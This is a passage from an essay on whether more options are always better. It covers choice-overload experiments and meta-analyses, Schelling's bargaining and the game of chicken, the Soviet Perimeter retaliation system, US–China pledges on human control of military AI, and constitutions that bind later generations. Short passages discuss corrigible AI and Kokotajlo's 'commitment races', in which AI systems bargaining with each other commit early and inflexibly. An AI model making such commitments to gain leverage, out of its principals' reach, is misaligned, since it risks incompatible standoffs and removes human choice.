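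Rozendal's two conditions would combine differently for a small group of humans than for a civilisation scattered among the stars, where many people might want to stop but have no way to coordinate. A small group could stop with a single order, but only if its members wanted to. Hutchinson suggests that the speed of AI progress makes control by a small group more likely, since some people have time to see that controlling superintelligence would be useful and to plan for it, but governments may not have time to respond. She also observes that human rulers usually have some use for other living people, so humanity would normally count as having survived under such a group.

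Hutchinson is not sure that preventing concentrated power deserves the same priority as preventing extinction. Attempts to shape the distant future usually fade within years or centuries, whereas extinction is clearly permanent. Ben Millwood replied that saving humanity this decade has lasting effects only if the danger of extinction later falls and stays low. People who expect this often do so because they think humanity will spread through space, but he pointed out that this could make humanity's ideas and social structures just as permanent.

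One way to keep a later decision open is to build corrigible AI systems, which accept correction from people. Gloor favours this because it gives people more time to notice and repair flaws in a system's goals. But corrigibility preserves the option only for those with the authority to make corrections. If they are a handful of officials or company executives, the option's value to everyone else depends on what those few people do.

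## The jam experiment and whether more choice makes people worse off

In the argument about extinction, an extra option could do harm because the people who had it might use it badly. An extra option can also burden the person who has it, even if she chooses sensibly and her choice affects nobody else.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin made this case in *Is more choice better than less?* (1982). *Dworkin on Choice*, a page of course notes from Pomona College, sets out the assumption he challenged. Nobody has to take an additional option, so it should leave people who don't want it no worse off and people who do want it better off. The same assumption lies behind the rule that adding a strain to a seed bank can never lower the bank's value.

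But an option can burden its holder before she decides whether to use it. She has to make the effort to find out about it and compare it with the others. She also becomes responsible for results that used to be bad luck, so she may blame herself if things go wrong. And other people can put pressure on her. For example, an employee whose firm closes at weekends doesn't have to explain why she is at home on Sunday. Once the firm makes weekend work optional, she has to turn it down to stay at home, and her manager may notice.

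A single new option can bring responsibility and pressure, but psychologists have mostly studied the effort of choosing from long menus. They have looked in particular at choice overload, a claimed effect in which a larger menu makes people less willing to choose or less satisfied with their choice.

### Jam, chocolates and essays

Research on the subject revived in 2000, when the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published three experiments. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010), a review of the field, describes them. In the first experiment, Iyengar and Lepper set up a tasting table at the entrance of an upscale grocery store with either 24 or 6 exotic jams. Everyone who came to the table received a coupon for a dollar off any jam of that brand. About 60% of passers-by stopped at the larger display and 40% at the smaller one. Of those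 who stopped, 3% bought a jar after seeing 24 jams, compared with 30% after seeing 6.

Of every thousand people who passed the larger display, 600 stopped and 18 bought jam, while of every thousand who passed the smaller one, 400 stopped and 120 bought jam. The larger display may have attracted people who were only curious, which would lower the share of visitors who bought anything. But that doesn't explain why so many fewer people bought jam overall, unless the two displays happened to be up when different sorts of customers were in the shop.

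Another experiment offered people 6 or 30 exotic chocolates. Those who chose from 30 enjoyed choosing more but found it more difficult and frustrating. They rated their satisfaction with the chocolate they picked at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those who chose from 6. When participants could take their payment as money or a box of chocolates, 12% of those who had chosen from 30 took the chocolates, compared with 48% of those who had chosen from 6. In a further experiment, students with more essay topics to choose from wrote worse essays.

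Each experiment compared a small menu with a large one, so none could show how many options it takes to produce the effect. Iyengar and Lepper deliberately used unfamiliar products so that people wouldn't go straight to a favourite, but most shoppers have favourites, and someone who always buys strawberry jam can ignore the other 23 jars. The people who left without jam also may not have been worse off, since they kept their money. The chocolate experiment gives better evidence of harm because it measured satisfaction, but the comparison involved only 67 people.

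In a later study, Iyengar, Gur Huberman and Wei Jiang looked at a more serious decision, whether to join an American company's retirement plan. They found that employees were less likely to join when their company offered more options. Missing out on a pension is a loss. But the researchers did not assign the options at random, and companies that offer many may differ from others in ways that also affect who joins.

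### Attempts to repeat the results

Benjamin Scheibehenne repeated the jam experiment with 504 people in an upscale German supermarket and found no sign of overload. Rainer Greifeneder repeated the chocolate experiment in a laboratory and found no difference between small and large selections. Another attempt, with jelly beans instead of chocolates, also failed. The new studies differed slightly from the originals in procedure and took place in a different country. But if such small differences can remove the effect, shopkeepers and legislators can't safely assume it will appear elsewhere.

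Scheibehenne and Greifeneder then worked with Peter Todd to collect every experiment they could find, including unpublished ones. Their meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, covered 63 conditions from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The small menus had 7 options on average and the large ones had 34.

Each result is the difference between the two groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary. A positive number means that the larger menu had worse results. The result was 0.77 for the jam experiment and 0.88 for the chocolate experiment, and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. The average over all 63 conditions was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12, so an average effect close to the size of the original ones is very unlikely.

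The individual results ranged from −1.89 to 1.21. The lowest came from an experiment that measured how many jelly beans people ate, and it is debatable whether eating more counts as doing better. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce so wide a range, although a few extreme studies accounted for much of the excess variation. Published papers were somewhat more likely to report overload than unpublished ones, and newer studies found it less often, as is common when a surprising first result attracts attention. The results did not depend on whether the choices were real or hypothetical, or on whether the experiment took place in the United States.

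People who already knew what they wanted, or knew the products well, tended to do better with the larger menu. Some experiments in the review varied this or another condition while comparing the same sizes of menu:

| What people chose | Easier condition | Effect | Harder condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolates | Clear prior preference | −0.36 | No clear preference | 0.72 |
| Coffee | Familiar with the choices | 0.09 | Unfamiliar with them | 0.64 |
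| MP3 players | 4 features described | −0.28 | 9 features described | 0.54 |
| Chocolates | No time pressure | 0.08 | Time pressure | 1.21 |

In each row, overload appears only in the harder condition. The experiments were small, with as few as 21 people in a condition, so the exact figures mean little. Scheibehenne and colleagues didn't think any of these conditions was enough to produce overload reliably. For example, most of the experiments that found no overload had left their options unsorted, although sorting options into categories had seemed to prevent overload in the coffee study.

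### How both reviews can be right

Five years later, a second meta-analysis seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed 99 observations from 7,202 people and identified four factors that make overload more likely: a difficult task, for instance because time is short; a complex set of options, such as one in which nothing is clearly best; uncertainty about one's own preferences; and a wish to spend as little effort as possible. Once they took these factors into account, the overall effect of a larger menu was statistically significant.

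The two reviews answer different questions. If a larger menu hurts people by 0.5 in half of all experiments and helps them by 0.5 in the other half, the average effect is zero, but anyone who knows which half a new case belongs to can predict a sizeable effect. The average also depends on which experiments researchers run. If psychologists had tested more hurried people with unfamiliar products, Scheibehenne and colleagues would have found more harm on average, with no change in how people choose.

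Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, give a more exact explanation. They assume that satisfaction first rises with the number of options and then falls, because a longer menu is more likely to contain something suitable but takes more work to examine. The best menu length varies with the circumstances. For example, someone who knows a lot about wine can look at more bottles before she tires, so her best menu is longer.

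Suppose three groups of people each have an ideal number of options, and people lose points equal to the square of the difference between that number and the number they are offered. If the ideal is 10, they lose 16 points with 6 options and 196 with 24, so an experimenter who compares these menus will report overload. If the ideal is 25, they lose 361 points with 6 options and only 1 with 24, so the experimenter will report that more is better. If the ideal is 15, they lose 81 points either way, and the experimenter will report no effect. All three groups would suffer from a menu of 100, but two of the three experimenters would find no sign that too many options can do harm.

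Scheibehenne and colleagues had looked for such a curve by plotting each effect against the size of the larger menu, and found almost no relation. We would expect this if the peak moves between experiments, because no single curve would fit them all. Zhang and Xu argue that the particular pattern of disagreement in the literature would be likely only if satisfaction rises and falls and its peak moves. They take this as strong evidence that overload exists.

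Later meta-analyses have also disagreed about whether the evidence supports the effect at all. But as Dworkin said, the claim that adding options never hurts a competent chooser now looks too strong. So does the claim that long menus generally make people unhappy. Neither review supports a fixed limit on how many options to offer.

### Self-care exercises and film posters

Recent experiments point in both directions too. In *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions*, Yeung, Leung and colleagues (2025) offered 652 people in Hong Kong short exercises to improve their mental health, such as mindful breathing or writing themselves a compassionate letter. Participants were randomly assigned to see 1, 4 or 16 exercises and could decline them all. About 25% of those who saw one exercise chose to practise it, while 51% of those who saw four and 56% of those who saw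 sixteen picked one. The difference between four and sixteen was small enough to be due to chance.

Yeung and colleagues had expected anxious people to do worse with a long list, because anxiety uses up attention, but they found tentative signs of the opposite. Among people with more symptoms of anxiety, those who chose from sixteen exercises tended to be more satisfied with their exercise and to feel it had helped them more. The researchers speculate that distressed people have a stronger need for relief and are more likely to find something suitable on a longer list.

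The benefit levelled off quickly. If each exercise had appealed independently to a quarter of participants, four exercises would have attracted 68% of them and sixteen 99%. The actual shares were well below these figures. Overload might be part of the reason, but it is at least as likely that many participants did not want to do any exercise, however many they saw.

In *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested two common ways to make choosing from many options easier. Participants chose among 6, 12, 16 or 24 film posters they had rated beforehand, while the researchers tracked their eyes and recorded their brains' electrical activity. In the first experiment, the researchers imitated a recommendation service by showing 17 people only posters they had rated highly, and compared these choices with choices among posters they had rated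 poorly. In the second, 28 people bookmarked some favourites, and the researchers compared their choices from sets containing these favourites with their choices from other sets of similar quality.

Both remedies made choosing faster. In the first experiment, the average time fell from 7.4 seconds to 5.9, and participants looked at 69% of the posters instead of 81%. The brain recordings suggested that they also examined each poster less deeply. But participants didn't choose any better. Seo and colleagues measured this by the gap between a participant's rating of the poster she chose and her rating of the best one on the screen. With the recommended posters, the gap grew as the sets got larger, and bookmarking didn't narrow it. Participants enjoyed the easier choices more and were more satisfied with the results, yet they were less confident and felt more regret.

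Seo and colleagues conclude that people used the help to save effort, so the overload remained. This is plausible, but their measure makes large sets look worse than they are. If you choose the best of 6 films, which rates 7 out of 10, and then choose a film that rates 8 from a set of 24 whose best rates 9, your performance falls by a point even though you got a better film. People who choose from large sets may well miss the best option more often and still end up with something better than a small set would have given them. In the first experiment, participants also liked all the recommended films, so they had little reason to search for the best one.

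### Whether rich societies already have enough choice

The psychologist Barry Schwartz drew a much broader conclusion in *The Paradox of Choice*, suggesting that too much choice could help explain why happiness has stagnated in rich countries while depression has increased. Some philosophers hold the related view that expanding people's choices is an important goal only up to a level that well-off people in rich liberal countries have more or less reached. The political philosopher Andreas Schmidt calls this the sufficiency view and argues against it.

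The strongest version of this view holds that societies above the level have a reason to reduce choice. A more moderate version holds that they have no reason to increase it. The weakest allows that more choice might still be slightly good, but never good enough to justify giving up something else for it. People who hold any of these views can welcome a new treatment for vertigo because it helps patients. They disagree with Schmidt about whether more options are also worth having regardless of what they are, which Carter calls non-specific value.

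Schmidt thinks defenders of choice have to take the psychology seriously, because if additional options made people miserable, the misery could easily outweigh the intrinsic value of choice. But he argues that the evidence is too weak to support the sufficiency view. The effect doesn't appear reliably in experiments, most of which concern shopping. The experiments also measure what happens within minutes, whereas the benefits of choosing well can last for years. Schwartz complained about how long it took him to buy jeans in a shop with too many styles. Schmidt replies that once Schwartz had found the best pair, he could keep buying the same style without searching again. The argument is stronger for careers, where a few hard months of deciding might improve several decades of work.

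He also argues that the ability to find an option is part of having it. If Amazon listed its millions of products in no order, customers would have far less choice in practice than they do now. On this view, overload is often a reason to sort options better, and good sorting gives people more freedom. Someone tired of choosing can also benefit from one more option, letting an expert decide.

Schmidt points out that depression rates outside the United States seem to have been fairly stable before the pandemic, and that reported happiness has risen in most countries over recent decades. He also cites Ronald Inglehart and colleagues, who analyzed surveys from 56 countries and found that people became happier where they felt freer to choose how to live.

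This last finding is weaker support than it seems. The surveys asked people how much free choice and control they felt they had, and cheerful people may report more of both whatever their circumstances. Feeling in control also isn't the same as having many options. A person with three good options and no one interfering may feel freer than a person with thirty options and a domineering family.

Schmidt also argues that if someone had said in 1982, the year of Dworkin's article, that people in northern Europe had enough choice, they would seem wrong today. People there now live longer, have more money, and are freer to live openly in same-sex relationships. He infers that we should be wary of the same claim about our own time. A defender of the sufficiency view could answer that these gains, like the treatment for vertigo, are valuable because of what they are, so they don't show that having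 more options is valuable as such.

That answer shows a difficulty in how Schmidt measures choice. He holds that every additional option increases a person's freedom of choice, but that valuable options increase it more. By this measure, ten extra years of healthy life add a lot of choice, and a fiftieth brand of bottled water adds almost none. This is sensible, but it makes his conclusion easier to accept than it first appears, because hardly anyone denies that societies should keep giving people better options.

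Schmidt's case against the strongest version of the sufficiency view is convincing, because nobody has good evidence that rich societies would be happier with less choice. The overload research gives little reason to reject the weaker versions. If extra options add almost no value once people have a fair number, experiments comparing about 7 options with about 34 should find an average effect near zero, and they do. To answer these versions, Schmidt has to rely on other reasons for wanting many options, such as the fact that people's tastes change more than they expect. A half-hour experiment can't show whether he is right about that.

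### From one person's menu to a generation's inheritance

In the experiments, each person has to look through a menu and choose from it herself. A generation inherits its options without each member having to do this. For example, a seed bank might hold a hundred thousand strains of barley, but no farmer would have to look through the whole list.

In the earlier barley example, keeping the drought strain alongside the ordinary one was worth 0.4 units a year. If each farmer had to spend effort worth 0.5 units every spring to compare the two, she would be better off with only one. But if one adviser compared them for a hundred farms, each farm's share of the effort would be 0.005 units, and almost all of the gain would remain. Most of a society's options are handled this way, with specialists examining them and discarding the majority before the rest reach the public. Overload is therefore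 a good reason to pay advisers, but not to empty the seed freezers.

Successors can ignore options, filter them or delegate the decision to someone else. The chocolate and coffee experiments suggest that ignoring options works best for people who know what they want. People who trust a shortlist may stop looking carefully, a drawback of filtering that Seo and colleagues helped to identify. This hardly matters when they are choosing a film, but it matters more if a legislature receives three policies from its staff and no longer asks what the staff left out.

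Some evidence suggests that people delegate less than would suit them. In the Zurich experiment on decision rights, most participants who held the right to decide passed up better gambles to keep it. A person who feels overwhelmed may therefore still refuse to let anyone else choose. But medical patients sometimes prefer a doctor to decide, particularly when they know little about the treatments.

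Delegation also raises the problem of indifferent rulers on a smaller scale. An adviser who earns a commission on the ordinary strain may recommend it just before a drought. AI assistants could compare far more options than any human adviser and do it cheaply for everyone, which would remove most of the effort that Dworkin had in mind. But their users would depend on whoever chose the assistants' goals, and if millions of people used the same assistant, one bad recommendation would affect all of them. It may be better to divide choices as the coding assistant did when it left real decisions to the programmer, with the machine making the routine choices and people making the important ones, though someone still has to judge which are important.

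Advisers and assistants don't remove the other two drawbacks of having more choice, responsibility and conflict, which can fall on whole generations. A town that has no control over its river treats a flood as a misfortune. Once it has a dam upstream, somebody decides each spring how much water to release, and the victims of a flood will blame that person. Residents may also quarrel every year over the level of the reservoir. They may still be right to want the dam, since floods kill people, but the responsibility is a real drawback of being able to prevent them. If the town hands the decision to an engineer, it is still responsible for its choice of engineer.

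These burdens would justify removing an option in advance only if later people could not deal with them better themselves, and usually they can. A generation that finds its seed catalogue too long can shorten it, and one that regrets its dam can often open the gates permanently, but nobody can bring back a strain that has died out. An option is harder to escape when the trouble comes from other people knowing about it. An employee who would rather not work on Sundays can't solve her problem by ignoring an offer of Sunday work, because her manager knows she could have accepted.

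## Bargainers and nuclear powers that remove their own options

The employee who dislikes Sunday work might reasonably vote for her firm to close on Sundays again, although this would remove one of her options. Precommitment means deliberately removing or penalising one's own later options to get a better result.

The economist Thomas Schelling made precommitment central to the theory of bargaining. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling 1956) considers situations in which more for one side means less for the other, as when two trucks full of dynamite meet on a road wide enough for one. Usually many outcomes would suit both sides better than no agreement, and each side knows that the other would rather give way than have the talks fail. They reach agreement when one side makes the last concession because it thinks the other won't. Schelling therefore writes that "freedom may be freedom to capitulate",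 since a bargainer who cannot concede has an advantage over one who can.

In his main example, a seller knows that a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, so he would walk away. If the seller would rather take $16,000 than keep the house, she has to accept that price, so the buyer gains by making some of his own options more expensive.

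The third party earns nothing from a sale at $16,000, so the seller can offer him a modest sum to cancel the bet. She and the buyer would then be bargaining as they were before it. Schelling suggests betting with many people, so that it would cost the seller too much to pay them all.

Bargainers have less artificial ways to bind themselves. Union officials who want $2 an hour may persuade their members that only an incompetent negotiator would accept much less. The officials would then lose their posts if they settled for $1.60. A government's negotiators can hold firm if a law limits what they may offer and the legislature will not meet in time to change it. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that he had the idea as a graduate student and then saw it in practice during five years of negotiations over foreign aid and military matters.

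### The game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. In this table of invented payoffs, Ann's result comes first and Ben's second:

| | Ben swerves | Ben keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Ann keeps going | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Ann wants to keep going if Ben will swerve, and to swerve if he won't. Ben is in the same position, and neither knows what the other will do. If Ben swerves with probability *p*, Ann's expected payoff is 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, from swerving, and 4*p* from keeping going. These are equal when *p* is ½. So if both drivers swerve half the time, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, which makes this an equilibrium. Each then has an expected payoff of 2, and they crash one time in four.

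Now suppose Ann pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window while Ben watches. Ben gets 1 if he swerves and 0 if he doesn't, so he swerves, and Ann gets 4. She has doubled her expected result by giving up an option. If Ben throws out his own wheel at the same moment, they both get 0.

The rule that an extra option can never hurt a sensible chooser fails here because Ben, unlike the weather in the barley example, reacts to Ann's options. In chicken, an option set *S* is worth

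max Σ *p(s | S)* × *v(x, s)*,

where *s* is what Ben does, *p(s | S)* is how likely he is to do it when he knows that Ann's options are *S*, and the maximum runs over the options *x* in *S*. When Ann can swerve or keep going, Ben swerves half the time and her best result is 2. When she can only keep going, he always swerves and she gets 4.

Ann's trick works only if Ben sees it. Schelling calls a commitment that the other side doesn't know about "a needless surrender of flexibility". If Ben doesn't see the wheel leave the car, he still swerves half the time. Ann's expected payoff is still 2, but the chance of a crash doubles to one half.

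Ben also has to believe that she can't undo it. Suppose he suspects that she has a spare wheel and would use it at the last moment. If he gives probability *q* to her being unable to steer, his expected payoff is 3 − 2*q* from swerving and 4 − 4*q* from keeping going. He swerves only if *q* is more than one half, so her commitment fails if he thinks she can probably still steer.

Finally, Ben must still be able to respond. Schelling imagines people bargaining by letter, where an offer binds its writer as soon as he signs it, but the other side learns of it only when it arrives. If the buyer signs for $16,000 while the seller is signing for $19,000, there can be no sale. For the same reason, it can help a bargainer to be out of reach, because the other side can't deter him from committing himself by telling him that they have already committed.

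The power to bind oneself is also an option, and two people can both be worse off for having it. Suppose Ann and Ben each decide whether to throw out the steering wheel before learning what the other has done. If only one does it, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both do it, each gets 0. If neither does, they play as before and each expects 2. In the equilibrium where they act alike, each throws out the wheel two-thirds of the time, and they crash almost half the time. Each then expects 4/3, less than the 2 they would expect if neither could remove the wheel.

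This problem could get worse if AI systems bargain with each other, since a program might prove that it is committed by letting another program read its code. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, described the danger in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). If a system learns that its rival is already committed, its best reply may be to give in, so each system has a reason to commit early, before it knows much about the other. Commitments made with so little knowledge are more likely to be incompatible. Being able to prove commitments could also help rivals keep a bargain, such as an agreement to divide future resources.

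### Retaliation without a decision

A country that has just suffered a devastating nuclear attack gains little by retaliating, because its own people are already dead. An enemy who expects the survivors to realize this may think it safe to attack. If the country has removed its own option not to retaliate, the enemy can no longer hope for restraint.

Automatic retaliation does not always make a difference. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from a strike that went unanswered and lose 100 from one that brought retaliation. The attacker would expect to gain only if the chance of retaliation were below one in eleven, or about 9%. A device that made retaliation certain would therefore prevent the attack if the chance had been 5%, but would change nothing if it had already been 60%. Such a device is most useful to a country whose enemy thinks it could kill the country's leaders or cut their communications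 before they ordered retaliation.

A country can also make its response close to automatic without a machine. During the Cold War, many Europeans doubted that the United States would risk nuclear war to defend them. The deterrence text *credible commitments* explains how American troops stationed in Europe helped ease this doubt. The Soviet army could not have invaded without killing tens of thousands of these troops, and after that an American president could hardly have stayed out of the war.

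On American radio in 1950, the physicist Leo Szilard described the extreme case, in which a country might try to deter attackers by building hydrogen bombs that could kill everyone on Earth. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, recounts this episode and describes the nearest real equivalent, a Soviet system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which came into service in 1985.

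Perimeter lay mostly dormant until a high official switched it on in a crisis. It then monitored sensors for the tremors, radiation and air pressure that nuclear explosions cause. If it detected an explosion on Soviet soil, it checked whether it still had a link to the General Staff, the military high command. If the link worked and no more signs of attack appeared for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, it shut down, since someone was presumably alive to give orders. If the link was dead, it gave launch authority to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker. That person could fire missiles that would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving weapons.

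Somebody therefore still had to decide. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped to build Perimeter, told Thompson that the high command had rejected several earlier designs that needed no human. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, is more cautious about how much freedom the people in the bunker would have had, which remains unknown, but he cites Soviet documents showing that the system never operated in a fully automatic mode.

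Those documents also record a 1980s proposal that closely follows Schelling's reasoning. In a period of high tension, the Soviet Union would have switched on an automatic mode and told its adversary it had done so. The idea did not win enough support among the leadership.

As a deterrent, the Soviet Perimeter system failed Schelling's condition that the other side must see the commitment. The Soviet military did not even tell its own arms negotiators about it, and George Shultz, the American secretary of state for most of the 1980s, told Thompson he had never heard of it. The United States, by contrast, kept command aircraft in the air that could order a launch if the command centres on the ground were destroyed, and made sure the Soviet Union knew.

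Yarynich and another former official, Alexander Zheleznyakov, said Perimeter was kept secret because its main purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders. Late in 1983 the United States put accurate new missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners thought they would have only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and the first explosions. Leaders who feared losing the ability to strike back might have launched at once because of a faulty radar or a flock of geese. With Perimeter switched on, they could wait without that fear. Both men may have wanted to make the system look good, and Thompson adds that the Soviets also feared the Americans would find a way to disable it. Still, their account explains the secrecy much better than deterrence does.

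If they are right, Perimeter let leaders wait without losing the ability to retaliate, much as the planner who leaves a river wild can still build the dam later. People who think it took away the choice to hold back would then be mistaken.

Podvig's account of Soviet procedure supports the same conclusion. In peacetime the weapons physically could not carry out a launch order. After an alarm, the leaders could issue a preliminary command that made a launch possible without ordering one. They would then wait for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and could still decide not to respond, for example if only one missile had arrived. They were prepared to lose most of their weapons while they waited. One Soviet document assumed that about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, enough to destroy 80 targets in the United States.

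### What a false alarm costs

On 26 September 1983, sunlight on high clouds caused Soviet satellites to report that the United States had launched several missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, looked for visual confirmation, found none and reported the alarm as false. The procedures that Podvig describes suggest that others would still have had chances to prevent a nuclear war, because the leadership would have had to discuss the alarm and would normally have waited for explosions, so the popular story that Petrov prevented one may overstate his role. But each of those chances depended on somebody being free not to launch.

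Perimeter's sensors were built to detect explosions on Soviet territory, not distant launches, which made this kind of mistake less likely. Mistakes were still possible, and RAND, an American research organisation, lists a false indication of attack by Perimeter as one of three ways an accidental nuclear war might begin.

Suppose a device that retaliates automatically would lower the yearly chance of a real attack from 1% to 0.6%, and that an accidental war would be as bad as a deliberate one. The device is worth having only if the chance of a false alarm setting it off is below 0.4% a year, or once in 250 years. Soviet designers set a much stricter target for their command system, requiring an unauthorised launch to be about as improbable as a catastrophic asteroid impact. But designers can't easily know whether a system meets such a target, because they can't test it in a real nuclear war.

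A commitment to retaliate deters because nobody can call it off, but this also means that nobody can stop retaliation triggered by a false alarm. Each added safeguard makes an accident less likely, but the enemy might also hope that somebody will use it to hold back. In the earlier example, a 9% chance of retaliation was enough to deter the attacker. A country facing such an enemy could therefore let its officers decide whether to retaliate and still deter a deliberate attack.

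### American and Chinese statements on human involvement

Governments have begun to promise that humans will keep making this choice. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. The Chinese government's summary of the meeting included the same point. The agreement took a year of difficult diplomacy, according to *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), published by the American security think tank CNAS.

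Xi met President Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a broader agreement. Bessent said that both presidents wanted humans to be involved in any military decision made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but it does not mention military decisions.

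In terms of the game of chicken, each side is promising not to throw out its steering wheel. That promise also removes an option, and the same conditions apply to it. The other side has to be able to see that the promise is being kept, which is difficult here because a satellite can photograph a missile silo but cannot show whether an officer or a program will send the launch order. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

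The word "involved" is also vague. Perimeter, as Thompson describes it, had a human involved, but that person might have been a junior officer alone in a bunker with a checklist and every sign that his country had just been destroyed. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would have done there, Yarynich said he did not know. Someone convinced by a machine's reports that an attack is under way may have little real choice, and better AI could make those reports more persuasive without making them infallible.

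Even so, the promise is probably in both countries' interests. Automating retaliation in secret would risk accidents without deterring anyone. If both countries did it openly, a false alarm in either one could start a war that no one could stop. They have done more to prepare for accidents than to accept formal limits. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that in September they agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. But both declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

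### Ulysses and the people whom constitutions bind

People also bind themselves when they have no opponent. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew block their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore any order to release him.

Ulysses distrusts his own later judgement, whereas Ann has no doubts about hers and wants to change Ben's behaviour. Their commitments therefore need different features. Ulysses could bind himself in secret, because the Sirens don't have to see the ropes or believe in them. The crew can also untie him once the ship has passed the island, but if Ann could get her wheel back in time to swerve, Ben would have no reason to give way.

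The political theorist Jon Elster used the story as a model of rational self-control in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). He thought then that a constitution could work similarly, with a people restraining in a calm moment what it might do in a passionate one. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he largely gave up the comparison because he had come to think that constitutions mostly bind other people, as when the group in power at the time of drafting protects its interests against later majorities. He also pointed out that no force outside a society can hold it to its decision, as the mast held Ulysses.

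The United States Constitution, for example, prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and forbade any amendment to that rule until then. The delegates who wanted this protection were restricting people who might want to end the trade, not guarding against a weakness of their own. The people it harmed most had no say.

When one generation binds the next, the people who choose the restriction are not the people who live under it. Ulysses agreed beforehand to be tied to the mast, but later generations cannot agree beforehand to the restrictions they inherit. They may approve later, as many Germans approve of the rule in their 1949 constitution that forbids any amendment weakening the protection of human dignity. Their approval is some evidence that the restriction was wise, but weak evidence if the restriction also shaped what they want, as it would in MacAskill's imagined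 dictatorship of contented citizens.

The earlier generation also has an unfair advantage in any conflict of interest with later ones because it always commits first, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws out her steering wheel before the other can. Later generations can't threaten it or bargain with it, and can only adjust to what it has done.

Binding successors can still benefit them when they will face opponents of their own. A state whose constitution makes it hard to default on its debts can usually borrow at lower interest, which saves later citizens money. But successors may also inherit a commitment that made sense against an enemy who no longer exists. Thompson found that Perimeter was still in service almost two decades after the Soviet Union dissolved.

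### Whether a harmful option can still be good in itself

Schelling's examples count against Kreps's assumption that nobody prefers part of a menu to the whole menu. Ann, who is neither confused nor weak-willed, prefers {keep going} to {swerve, keep going}.

These cases do not show that options lack intrinsic value. Most people think health is good for its own sake, even though a healthy man may be conscripted and killed in a war that a sick man escapes. We would say that his health still had value despite its terrible effects. Similarly, a defender of options can say that the ability to swerve is good in itself, but that its bad effects for Ann outweigh this value. If its intrinsic value were 0.1 on the scale of the payoffs, she would be right to give it up to gain 2.

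The example does set an upper limit on the option's intrinsic value, which must be less than 2 if Ann is right to throw out the wheel. Someone who thought that no gain could justify losing an option would have to advise her to keep the wheel, and presumably give Ulysses the same advice. A duty to conserve options can therefore be at most one consideration among several.

Strictly speaking, it is also Ben's knowledge that Ann can swerve, rather than the option itself, that keeps her from getting the better result. Suppose she had a hidden spare wheel and Ben was certain that she couldn't steer. He would still swerve, and if he unexpectedly failed to, she could save herself. People remove real options because, as Schelling says, it is easier to prove something true than something false.

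The spare wheel also allows a fairer test of intrinsic value, like the one with the two fasting women. Suppose two drivers both believe they cannot steer, their opponents swerve, and both get 4, but one driver has a spare wheel under her seat without knowing it. It is not obvious that she is better off than the other driver, just as it was not obvious that the woman with the full larder was better off, and bargaining theory does not help decide.

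Schelling's argument is also limited in scope, because in his examples people who bind themselves gain at someone else's expense. The buyer saves what the seller loses, and Ann's 4 and Ben's 1 add up to less than the 6 they would share if both swerved. A generation deciding what to leave its successors can use his argument only where there is an opponent to influence. Destroying a strain of barley, for example, would not change how often droughts occur.

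## Agreements made before advanced AI to share power afterwards

Each country racing to build superintelligence might gain by binding itself to an agreement before anyone knows who will win. The usual advice is to wait. For example, *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* recommends ending the period of acute danger before making any lasting decisions. Fin Moorhouse partly disagrees, arguing in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) that some good bargains are possible only while people don't know how things will turn out.

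### Bargains that depend on ignorance

A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy while neither knows whether lightning will strike the house. After a strike, no insurer will sell her that policy. Economists call this loss of trade the Hirshleifer effect. *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices* (Hatchondo 2005) mentions a survey of families with a hereditary form of breast and ovarian cancer, in which 57% of those interviewed declined a free genetic test. One reason was that they might lose their health insurance. The information does not have this drawback if people can insure before they learn it.

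The planner who delayed the dam gained from what she learned because it helped her choose a better project. Learning whose house will burn doesn't help two owners share the risk of fire, and it gives the owner whose house is safe a reason to refuse to share it.

Moorhouse describes three kinds of bargain that people must make early. One kind sets each party's share, as when two powers agree to divide future resources before either knows which will dominate.

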